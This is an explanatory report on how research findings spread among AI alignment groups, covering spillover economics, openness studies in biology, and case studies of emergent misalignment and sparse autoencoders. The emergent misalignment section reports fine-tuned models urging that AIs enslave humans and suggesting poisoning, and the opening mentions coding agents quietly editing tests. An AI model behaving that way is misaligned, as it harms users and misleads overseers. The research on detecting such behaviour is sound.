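# Knowledge spillovers and broad participation in AI alignment research

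## What are knowledge spillovers, and who does alignment research?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. One project might train a chatbot to say when it doesn't know an answer. Another might check whether a coding agent, an AI system that works through programming tasks on its own, has quietly edited the tests it was supposed to pass. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes, and they publish much of what they produce, including papers, code, datasets and sometimes trained models.

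"AI safety" is a broader term than "alignment". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including company procedures and government standards. It uses "alignment" only for the technical problem of making highly capable systems behave compatibly with human values, even under attack or in situations unlike their training. Most estimates of the field's size count people working on safety, so they include many who would not describe their work as alignment.

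A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one group gets from another group's research without paying for it. Suppose a company's researchers build a tool for spotting when a model is lying and put the code online. A doctoral student in another country downloads it and saves four months of work, and the company earns nothing from the time she saved.

The participation effect is the change in a field's rate of progress that comes from having more, or more varied, people in it. If thirty newcomers take up lie detection, the field may test its untried ideas sooner, or the newcomers may all run versions of the same experiment. Progress could even slow for a while if they take up the time of the few people able to supervise them. The distinction between participation and spillovers matters to funders, since one who believes mainly in spillovers will pay for documentation and free tools, while one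 who believes mainly in participation will pay for fellowships.

### Why leaks can mean too little research

Economists distinguish the private return on research, which goes to whoever paid for it, from the social return, which also includes everyone else's gain. Suppose a project costs *c*, brings its own group a benefit *b*, and brings all other groups a benefit *s*. A self-interested group does the project when *b* > *c*, but the project is worthwhile for society whenever *b* + *s* > *c*. If the cost is 10, the private benefit is 6, and the outside benefit is 9, nobody does the project even though its total benefit is 15. Kenneth Arrow made a version of this argument in 1962, and it remains a standard case for public funding of science.

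The calculation is different for a group that wants the whole field to succeed. If it values other groups' gains at some fraction *α* of its own, it goes ahead when *b* + *αs* > *c*. At *α* = 0.5, the project above is worth 10.5 to the group, which exceeds the cost of 10, so the group does it. A non-profit whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe should have an *α* close to 1, and the benefit to other groups is most of its reason to do the project. A frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) is probably somewhere in between. It has a reason to share safety methods, because an accident with a competitor's model could hurt the whole industry, but it also competes for customers. Even when a group values spillovers, somebody still has to clean up the code and answer questions about it, which adds to *c*.

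How far a finding spreads also depends on its form. Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, such as a theorem, a dataset or a training recipe. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on mainly by working together. For example, a paper on lie detection can give the exact formula for the detector but leave out how the researchers learned to tell a real signal from one that only tracked answer length, so a reader who follows the formula may get meaningless results and not know why.

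How much a group gains from a spillover also depends on its own skill. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability comes largely from what the firm already knows, and that firms build it up as a by-product of doing their own research. The recipient of a spillover therefore doesn't pay for the original work, but still needs expertise to use it. A ministry with no machine-learning staff gets very little from a published interpretability tool, however good the tool is. Absorptive capacity also complicates the discouraging arithmetic above. If a group must do research to understand other people's, then useful spillovers give it an extra reason to do some.

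### How researchers measure spillovers

Researchers can't directly observe knowledge passing from one group to another, so they look for traces, most often citations. The classic method comes from research on patents. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) asked whether inventors learn more from people nearby. For a patent from Boston, for example, they would find the later patents that cite it and count how many also come from Boston. A high share could simply mean that Boston has many firms in that field, so they matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original. If 15% of the citing patents and 6% of the controls came from Boston (invented numbers), the estimated local spillover would be 9 percentage points. They found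 such an excess for countries, states and metropolitan areas. It was especially clear for metropolitan areas, and it faded over time.

Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, objected to the controls because a technology class is broad. If one class includes both surgical lasers and barcode scanners, and the laser firms are in Boston while the scanner firms are in Texas, then a scanner patent is a bad control for a laser patent. The laser patents will seem to show local learning merely because the laser industry is local. When Thompson and Fox-Kean chose controls by different criteria, the strong evidence for spillovers within states and metropolitan areas disappeared, but the evidence that knowledge stays within countries largely survived.

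Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2013), in *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, measured distances between places instead of using state and city borders, and still found localisation with fine-grained controls. Thompson (2006), in a separate paper also titled *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, compared inventors' citations with those added by patent examiners, which are often to work the inventor may never have seen. American inventors' citations were 25% more likely than examiners' citations to match the state or metropolitan area of the citing patent. This is decent evidence that inventors learn from their surroundings, though some citations record no learning by the inventor.

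Researchers sometimes cite a paper because a reviewer asked for references, or to be polite, fill in background or disagree. A citation therefore shows that somebody connected two pieces of work, but not that the earlier one helped the later one get further. Knowledge can also spill over without a citation, as when a researcher reads a blog post about a failed experiment, drops her own plan to run it, and never mentions the post. Matched controls would help with citations that don't reflect a spillover, but in a field as small as alignment it may be hard to find a second paper on the same narrow question from the same month.

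Reuse of materials is stronger evidence. A group that runs its experiments on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, study and modify) has used somebody else's work, although it might have managed with a substitute.

Shared authorship is another sign of knowledge spillovers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, preferred it to citations, which they consider a noisy and imperfect sign that one community has taken in another's ideas. Co-authors have worked together, but they have usually also shared the time and expense of the research. A joint paper is therefore better evidence of a channel through which knowledge could flow than of one group benefiting from research it didn't help produce.

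Comparing the wording of papers can reveal uncited borrowing, but it can also mistake coincidence for borrowing, since groups that haven't read each other's work may test the same new model and describe it in similar language. Matching keywords can mislead too, because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. Partly for this reason, Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a study of conference papers, used a language model to read titles and abstracts instead.

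Replication would be a better sign than any of these, because a group can hardly rebuild an experiment without understanding it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test (a deliberate attempt to make the system fail) of its central claim. One person coded the papers, and the confidence interval for the share citing such a check extends to 27.8%. A paper also can't cite a replication that appears after it, so the true replication rate is probably higher than the pilot suggests.

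### Who does the work, and how many they are

Alignment researchers also work outside the frontier laboratories, at non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR (which tests what AI systems can do), university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and government bodies, above all the UK AI Security Institute. Training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with established researchers for a few months, and some of their projects become published papers. The field has no clear boundary, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws its collection of safety papers from organisations as different as Meta, the UK institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian non-profit.

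The latest headcount covers only companies. It comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's digest of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson estimated that roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, work full-time on safety. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI. Mentat fairly criticizes the count for not defining safety work.

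Figures for the whole field are older. In 2025, 68 active organisations had about 620 full-time equivalent technical safety staff, and policy, governance and advocacy groups employed nearly 500 more. These estimates come mostly from the organisations' own websites. They leave out many Chinese groups and most academics who work on safety but don't belong to a body with "safety" in its description, and they count Apart Research, a non-profit, twice. They also list only 15 people at OpenAI. That number is unlikely to have grown to 200 in under a year, so the two counts almost certainly use different definitions of who works on safety.

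Counting authors makes the field look far bigger. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for terms from safety and ethics (the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy), used a language model to remove false matches, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Based on keyword scores, they classified 9,634 of these people as working purely on safety, 7,264 purely on ethics and 3,792 on a mixture. Most were not regular contributors, since only 4,564 had two or more papers in the set, and just 1,233 of those worked purely on safety.

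Much of the size comes from a broad definition of safety that includes robustness (whether a system copes with noisy or hostile inputs) and every kind of explainability. Silva used a narrower definition, counting only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. By that definition, 2,182 of the 69,290 papers ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 were safety papers. The yearly number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282.

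Silva then looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Only 27% were in the narrow safety class. Another 31% were in general reliability and explanation, 32% in ordinary machine learning and about 10% in ethics. If authors are distributed across these classes in the same proportions as papers, which they may not be, only about 2,600 of the 9,634 safety authors would be in the narrow class. Silva also counted 4,226 ethics papers, 42% of them on fairness and discrimination. Including all the ethics papers would nearly triple the narrow total.

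Silva's count excludes workshops, preprints and company reports, which matters for alignment in particular. It contains just 14 papers on scheming and deception, and 2 on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is untrustworthy. Silva takes numbers like these as a sign that researchers neglect the catastrophes they warn about. The numbers may be low partly because laboratories and non-profits often publish on these topics outside conferences.

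There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whose work should count as alignment research. An engineer who makes an image classifier work with a smudged lens wants good average performance, while alignment researchers worry about the worst case, including a system that behaves well because it is being tested. Navaie argues that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of AI, but that in alignment the other 0.1% could include a catastrophe. On this view, work aimed at something else will seldom help with the hardest alignment problems. Another worry is that if every gain in reliability counts as safety, companies will have an incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety work.

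But the problems overlap a good deal. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers who study interpretability and ethics researchers who study transparency both face models that nobody can see into. Silva points to several papers, published as ethics research, which found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. Silva also argues that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves Black people out. Whether or not one accepts that larger argument, these papers look like alignment research on the plain definition, because they detect a trained system failing some of its users.

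The key question about robustness work is how much an hour of it contributes to alignment. If it is worth a fifth of an hour of dedicated alignment work, about 3,100 full-time robustness researchers would contribute as much as the 620 people in the 2025 count. If it is worth a fiftieth, it would take 31,000. Nobody has measured that fraction, and guesses differ by at least a factor of ten. How broadly alignment research is defined also changes what a spillover is. When an alignment team borrows a method from robustness researchers, a broad definition treats this as one alignment group helping another, while a narrow one treats it as alignment benefiting from a much larger neighbouring field.

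## Does opening up results and materials speed later research?

Papers with shared data or materials often get more citations than papers without them. This doesn't prove that sharing helps, because researchers are more likely to share good work and also more likely to use it. Economists call this problem selection. Suppose an alignment team builds four lie detectors and releases the code for only the best one. That detector will probably lead to more follow-on research, meaning later work that uses an earlier finding, method, dataset or material, than the other three. But it might have done so even if the team had described all four in a paper and released no code.

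The team could solve the problem by choosing at random which detectors to release. The released and unreleased ones would then be equally good on average, so any later difference in use would come from the release. Economists have mostly had to look for events that come close to random selection, such as a funding crisis that forces a laboratory to hand its cell collection to a public archive.

### Difference-in-differences

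The usual way to analyse such an event is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the event affected with the change in a similar group that it left alone. Suppose a set of papers gets 4 citations each per year. An archive then opens their materials, and the figure rises to 8. Over the same period, citations to similar papers whose materials stay closed rise from 4 to 5. The estimated effect is

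(8 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 3

so opening accounts for 3 extra citations a year, and the fourth would have come anyway. In percentage terms, the opened papers got 60% more citations than the 5 they would otherwise have had.

If the opened papers were better to begin with, the subtraction removes the constant gap between them and the closed papers. The method still assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the event. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether citations to the two groups moved together beforehand. If citations to the opened papers were already rising faster, the estimate is suspect.

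Displacement is harder to detect. Suppose both groups would have risen to 6 citations per paper if nothing had been opened, and the closed papers only reached 5 because some researchers switched to the opened ones. Then opening added 2 citations to each opened paper and took 1 from each closed paper. The estimate is still 3, but the field gained only 1 citation per pair of papers.

### Cell lines that moved to a public archive

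Biologists often can't build on an experiment without the cells it used. They can ask the scientist who has them, but that scientist may refuse, ask for co-authorship or send the wrong cells. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that dozens of widely used cell lines were contaminated with HeLa cells, which came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer. Biological resource centres deal with these problems by storing cells, checking their identity and supplying them to any qualified scientist.

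Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, estimated what such a centre adds to later research. They studied the American Type Culture Collection, the largest in the world, which took over three smaller collections. According to their 2006 working paper of the same name, the moves had little to do with the cells. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering were short of money, and Adi Gazdar, who kept the third collection at the National Cancer Institute, took a job in Texas. A paper had first described each cell line, often years before the move, so Furman and Stern could count citations to that paper before and after the move.

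The selection effect was large. Even before the transfer, papers linked to these cells got nearly twice as many citations as control papers from the same journal and year. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would have attributed that whole gap to the archive.

The archive still increased citations. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, the final sample had 108 papers and 108 controls, and citations to the first group rose by 57 to 135% after the transfer, depending on the statistical model. The gain grew over the years, while most papers are soon forgotten. One case outside the sample suggests why. In the late 1960s, Thomas Brock found a microbe in Yellowstone's hot springs. It had no obvious use, but the archive kept it. More than 15 years later, researchers at the Cetus Corporation needed a material that could survive repeated heating, and they used the archive's collection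 to develop a practical version of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA.

Some of the gain probably came from trust in the materials, and some from easier access. Citations rose by 70% for papers in leading journals but by 116% for papers in lesser-known ones, whose findings readers had more reason to doubt. In the working paper, the gain was smaller for cells the archive sold at higher prices, which suggests cost mattered too. The study can't show how much each contributed, because the archive checked the cells and made them easier to get at the same time.

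The sample is small, and nearly all of it comes from two transfers in the early 1980s. If something else made those tumour cells more popular at about that time, it would look like an effect of the archive, although Furman and Stern found no clear rise in citations before the transfers. They also checked whether scientists had merely switched to the archived cells. In that case, closely related papers by the same authors should have lost citations, but they gained some. This is good evidence that the archive increased follow-on research on these materials. But the original collections already shared their cells freely, so the study measures a move from informal to reliable sharing and provides little evidence about the effects of ending secrecy.

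Furman and Stern also roughly estimated that archiving materials lowers the cost of a citation by a factor of ten. Funders should be careful with this number, since archives depend on original research, and an extra citation to an old paper may be worth less than a new discovery.

### Mice that came with fewer conditions

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied laboratory mice to which DuPont had actively restricted access. The company controlled patents on two methods of engineering them. The Onco method inserts genes that make mice prone to cancer and other diseases, and the Cre-lox method switches off genes in chosen tissues. DuPont's licence required researchers to report their progress to the company every year and limit informal exchanges of mice, according to a draft of the paper (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009). It also entitled DuPont to revenue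 from any commercial product of the research.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated an end to these conditions for academics, for Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. Afterwards, a researcher only had to fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse. Access didn't change for mice made with a third method, Knock-out, which deletes genes. The University of Utah had a patent on that method but never enforced it, so these mice had been available all along and could serve as controls, as could mice with natural mutations.

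The researchers linked 2,171 engineered mice to the papers that first described them, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Scientists who use a mouse normally cite its original paper, so citations to these papers are a better record of use than most citations. Roughly a tenth of the mouse papers in the draft's similar sample were about Cre-lox or Onco mice.

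Citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers increased relative to the controls, and most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and had more keywords that were new to papers on that mouse. Among mouse papers from 1992 to 1994, the rate of new keywords kept falling for Knock-out mice after the agreements but rose for the other two types. The mouse research became more varied, whereas experiments with programming contests suggest that early disclosure can lead competitors towards the same approach.

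A high entry cost can explain the pattern. A laboratory that already has a mouse can keep using it for similar experiments, while a newcomer with a speculative idea must first pay for a licence, and the idea may fail. Murray and colleagues also give a simple model of how openness helps existing lines of research to continue. Suppose an academic wants to take the next practical step in her own line with probability *α*, and otherwise works on something she enjoys more. If research is open, a scientist from a neighbouring line can see the abandoned step and takes it up with probability *φ*. The chance that somebody attempts it rises from *α* to

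*α* + (1 − *α*)*φ*

With *α* = 0.6 and *φ* = 0.25 (invented numbers), that is a rise from 60% to 70%.

Openness could also reduce early research if the people who do it lose some of the reward to those who build on it. The published study found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. This is reassuring about academics, who mostly want other scientists to use their work, but less so about companies, which weigh commercial interests before they publish.

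The measures of variety have a weakness, since an increase in papers citing a mouse will by itself bring some new keywords. The share of newcomers is more convincing, though a "newcomer" here is anyone who had not cited that mouse before, which could include an experienced mouse geneticist. Academics had lobbied for the agreements for years, so the change was not accidental, although the draft argues that nobody expected its timing or scope. Some scientists had already been sharing the mice informally, in violation of DuPont's terms, which would make the estimated effect too small.

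### Gene data and gene patents

In 1999 the company Celera began sequencing the human genome in competition with the public Human Genome Project. The public project put its data online within 24 hours. Celera released a draft genome in 2001 and let academics use it for non-commercial research, but it banned redistribution and required a licence for commercial use. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, which it had done for all of Celera's genes by 2003.

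Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this history to study whether even short-lived restrictions reduce later research. Of 27,882 genes, 1,682 were under Celera's terms for some time. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Some of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately sequenced medically important genes first. Celera's genes had fewer publications even before anyone sequenced them. When Williams adjusted for those earlier publications, the estimated reductions in research and testing were around 20 to 30%.

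She then compared each gene with itself over time. After a gene left Celera's control, publications about it increased at once and stayed higher. She estimated that Celera's terms reduced publications by 0.11 per gene per year, about 45% of the mean.

Her third test is the most convincing, because it uses only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, so the later group was restricted for one more year. Earlier publications did not predict which genes were resequenced first. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged, but the later group remained less likely to have a known link to a human trait or disease. The data are consistent with the later group losing a year of research that the field never made up.

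Williams's outcomes are closer to real progress than citations are, since patients can use a diagnostic test. The 20 to 30% reduction is close to the 20 to 40% gain in citations that she quotes from an early draft of the mouse study. But she did not try to judge whether Celera was good for science overall. Many observers thought competition from Celera sped up the public project, and getting the genome sooner could be worth some temporary restrictions. Williams calculates that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more publications if scientists had studied them as much as the other genes sequenced that year. That figure doesn't adjust for selection, and displacement is a problem here too, since some of the missing research may have gone to unrestricted genes instead.

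Patents seem to have done much less harm than Celera's terms. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on later research or commercial investment. Patented genes looked more valuable even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would make patents look good for follow-on research, whereas selection made Celera's terms look worse than they were.

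One of their two methods relied on patent examiners, as Ouellette (2015), in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*, notes. The idea is that some examiners grant patents more readily than others, and which examiner an applicant gets is largely a matter of luck. Suppose lenient examiners approve 80% of applications and strict ones 40%, and the genes they handle later have 2.0 and 2.1 publications on average. Then the estimated effect of a patent is

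(2.0 − 2.1) / (0.8 − 0.4) = −0.25

publications per gene. The numbers are invented, but the real estimates were likewise too small to matter much.

The two findings are compatible because a patent and Celera's contract restrict different things. A patent gives its owner a legal claim, but anyone can read the published application and pass the sequence on, whereas Celera's contract controlled the data itself. The knock-out mice also fit this explanation, because they were patented and still spread freely. Access conditions seem to matter more than formal ownership, though neither study tests this directly. A few patents could also have blocked important work even if the average effect was near zero.

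### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Cell lines, mice and gene data are specific inputs, but *Frontier knowledge and scientific production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines the effects of scientists losing contact with much of the world's research. The First World War interrupted scientific exchange between the two sides, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies continued after the fighting ended. Citations to recent foreign work fell after 1914, and paper titles from different countries became less alike.

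War disrupts science in many ways besides cutting off foreign research, so a general decline after 1914 would be weak evidence that the lost access mattered. Iaria and colleagues therefore compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with scientists who had relied on the best research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost more of the knowledge it depended on.

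Iaria and colleagues report that the first group's work suffered more. These scientists published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute losses.

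This is the strongest evidence that access to a few excellent results can matter more than access to many ordinary ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of published papers. The war also stopped the visits, letters and conferences through which scientists could ask how an experiment had been done, and those who relied on foreign research probably lost more foreign contacts. Reliance on foreign work may also have been more common in certain fields, and the war may have affected those fields differently.

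### Open data, code and preprints

Most decisions about openness today are smaller, such as whether to post a preprint (a version of a paper put online before peer review), upload the data or release the code. Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues (2024) examined these choices in about 122,000 papers, most from the publisher PLOS, in *An Analysis of the Effects of Sharing Research Data, Code, and Preprints*. Papers with a preprint had about 20.2% more citations, and papers with data in an online repository had 4.3% more. Sharing code was not associated with a significant gain.

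These are correlations, despite the word "effects" in the title. The researchers adjusted for the field, publication date, number of authors and references, and the authors' earlier citation record. But two papers can match on all of these when one has a more exciting result, and its authors may post it sooner. If a preprint lets people hear about a finding six months before its journal publication, the published paper may also collect citations earlier without getting many more in the long run.

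The estimate for data is less stable than its small margin of error (0.8 percentage points) suggests. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found a 25% advantage for data in repositories, compared with data that authors supplied on request or in supplementary files. The result for code is also uncertain. Only 12% of the papers shared any code, and about 7,700 were in computing, where code is most likely to be what other researchers mainly want. People can also use code without citing the paper. Colavizza and colleagues mention another study in which a paper's monthly citations increased after its code became public. This before-and-after comparison is somewhat more informative, but without a control group it can't rule out that interest was rising anyway.

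Free papers can also be hard to find. In *Discoverability matters*, Maddi, Xi and colleagues (2026) examined which scientific papers patents cite. Patents cited a disproportionate number of free papers in established subscription journals and on publishers' websites. Yet papers from fully open-access journals were at least as close in wording to the patents that cited them. Maddi and colleagues conclude that inventors and examiners tend to pick what their search tools show them. This is a correlation too, and similar wording is only a rough sign that an inventor used a paper. If their conclusion is right, removing a paywall helps less when the paper remains hard to find.

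### How far the results apply to alignment research

Alignment research materials are usually easy to copy. Anyone can download a dataset in minutes, while a laboratory has to breed and ship a mouse, so a release can reach far more people than the cell archive did. But alignment researchers already put many papers and much code online for free, so there is less to gain from opening them further. The larger gains should come from things that are still closed, such as a company's internal test results or the weights (trained parameters) of its best models.

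The cell archive checked materials as well as sharing them, and in alignment the checking could be as useful as the access. A downloaded dataset doesn't become contaminated like a cell line, but its labels can be wrong from the start, and because it is easy to copy, the errors spread to everyone who uses it. Navaie's pilot study also suggested that alignment papers rarely cite independent replications. An archive that ran the code and checked the labels before accepting a submission might therefore help later research more than another free download site would.

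Alignment experiments are also fast. A team can often retrain a small model and test it within weeks, whereas developing a new mouse line took at least 18 months. If a full round of alignment research takes two months, a one-year delay like the one for some of Celera's genes would hold up six rounds of follow-on work, compared with less than one in mouse genetics.

Working fast shortens the delay from secrecy when a group can rebuild what another group keeps closed. If rewriting a private tool takes three weeks, secrecy delays each group by at most three weeks, though twenty groups doing this would together waste more than a year of work. The benefit of archived cells grew over many years, but a result about one AI model may lose much of its value when developers replace that model.

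Access to the most capable models is the closest parallel to DuPont's mice. An outside group can't afford to rebuild such a model, but it can usually pay to send the model questions, which is enough for many tests of behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, requires the weights or special access from the company. The mouse study suggests that easier access would mainly bring in new groups with different ideas, and they would probably gain the most in interpretability.

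Open-weight models already provide some of this access, much as the knock-out mice did. But a researcher who received a Cre-lox mouse had the same kind of animal as everyone else, while an open-weight model may lack the abilities that make a company's best model worrying. Large models are also expensive to run, so free weights may be of little use to a university group with two graphics cards unless somebody also pays for the computing.

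## How do papers, code and open models carry findings between alignment groups?

Alignment research has no equivalent of the mouse study, because nobody has opened half of the field and kept the other half closed. The next best method is to follow a finding from group to group and see what each one reused. Emergent misalignment, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are good cases because many people built on them and wrote down what they reused. That also makes them a biased sample, since a dataset that nobody downloaded leaves no such record. These cases can therefore show how findings spread but not how often.

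### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune language models, which means training them a little further on a small, specialised dataset. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, some of them at the non-profit Truthful AI, reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The examples contained only coding requests and answers, but the model started telling people that AIs should enslave humans. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested muffins with antifreeze. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The group called the effect emergent misalignment.

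Evans and his colleagues found by accident that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in other ways. They were studying whether models can describe their own habits, and when the model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, they began asking it ordinary questions. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code*, quotes Evans as saying that they had no full explanation and were releasing datasets to help others follow up. They had adapted their own insecure code from a dataset released earlier by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024).

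Four months later, in June 2025, OpenAI researchers published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They took 44 test prompts from Betley's group but generated their own training data, including bad advice in eight fields from car maintenance to law. Every bad-advice dataset caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect.

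OpenAI's researchers could also look inside GPT-4o, whereas Betley's group could only train it through OpenAI's service. They searched its internal activity for features, meaning patterns that seem to stand for one concept, that grew stronger after the bad training. One of these features responded most to quotations from villains and other unpleasant characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Training on 120 examples of secure code was also enough to repair a model that insecure code had misaligned. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that training on bad advice also weakens features linked to the helpful assistant. Strengthening one of them brought misalignment below 1%.

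Also in June, Edward Turner and colleagues at Imperial College London found a way to study the effect with much less compute. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports tips, and produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and was almost always coherent. They released their models, and *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the persona research, recommended them to other researchers.

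Beginners could now join in. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a forum post, describes how trainees on ARENA, a course in alignment engineering, replicated and extended the finding on small open models in a single project week. Some small-scale attempts failed. *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, a personal blog post, reports training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for about five and a half hours on one modest graphics card, after which all 40 of the model's answers were harmless. That is weak evidence against the effect, because Turner's group had already found Gemma models unusually resistant, and a sample of 40 could easily contain no harmful answers even if the true rate were 5%.

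Outsiders made more important corrections in 2026. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result, but only 2 of their 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. They also noted that Betley's group had picked its eight main questions after seeing which ones drew interesting answers. The misalignment rate was about 6% on the 48 questions the group had fixed in advance, compared with 20% on the eight main questions.

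Smaller models can also become misaligned, however. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found misalignment rates of 17 to 35% in four open models, none larger than 27 billion parameters. They trained the models on bad medical, legal and security answers instead of insecure code, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

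Their study, from the University of Bonn, is also the clearest example of spillovers in this case. The test questions came from Betley's group, the training data from another follow-up (Chua and colleagues, 2025), and the method for comparing models from OpenAI. Google DeepMind and another pair of researchers had already trained the tools for reading the models' features, and a public website supplied most of the labels. To find out where the misaligned personas come from, the Bonn group searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. OpenAI had found a hint of this in 2025, when human-written data produced misaligned answers mainly in models that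 had also become incoherent. Every dataset known to cause the effect came from a language model, so if the result holds up, some of the alarm about ordinary bad data is misplaced.

Reuse can also introduce new errors. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, took Turner's financial dataset and had GPT-4o write a safe counterpart to each risky answer. Training on about 40 of the safe examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, and the repair seemed to last. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After matching the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again, and they concluded that the difference in length had caused most of the apparent rapid repair. This is a good reason to check OpenAI's similar result for the same problem, but it doesn't refute that result, because Rao and colleagues had created the long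 answers themselves and tested only one base model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret because the same one may respond to, say, both legal language and fruit. A common explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains, it turns the activity *x* into a much longer list *c*,

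*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *c*. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to make the rebuilt version accurate while keeping most entries of *c* at zero. Each entry of *c* is a feature. One SAE that Vetter and colleagues used, for Google's Gemma 3 27B model, has about 262,000 features, of which around 50 are active at a time. A researcher can look up which texts activate a feature most, give it a name, and add it to the model's activity to see what changes.

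Two groups applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models at almost the same time. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar result in early October. Both groups built on earlier work. Wang and colleagues trace the technique to 1990s research on sparse coding and to later papers on overlapping concepts. Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's co-authors, had posted early results in December 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field.

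The idea of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was public, but using them on a good model was expensive. In *Gemma Scope* (August 2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that the cost of training a full set of SAEs was limiting research outside industry. The company had the computing power to train them, and the team released SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Anyone could download them or try them in a browser on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features.

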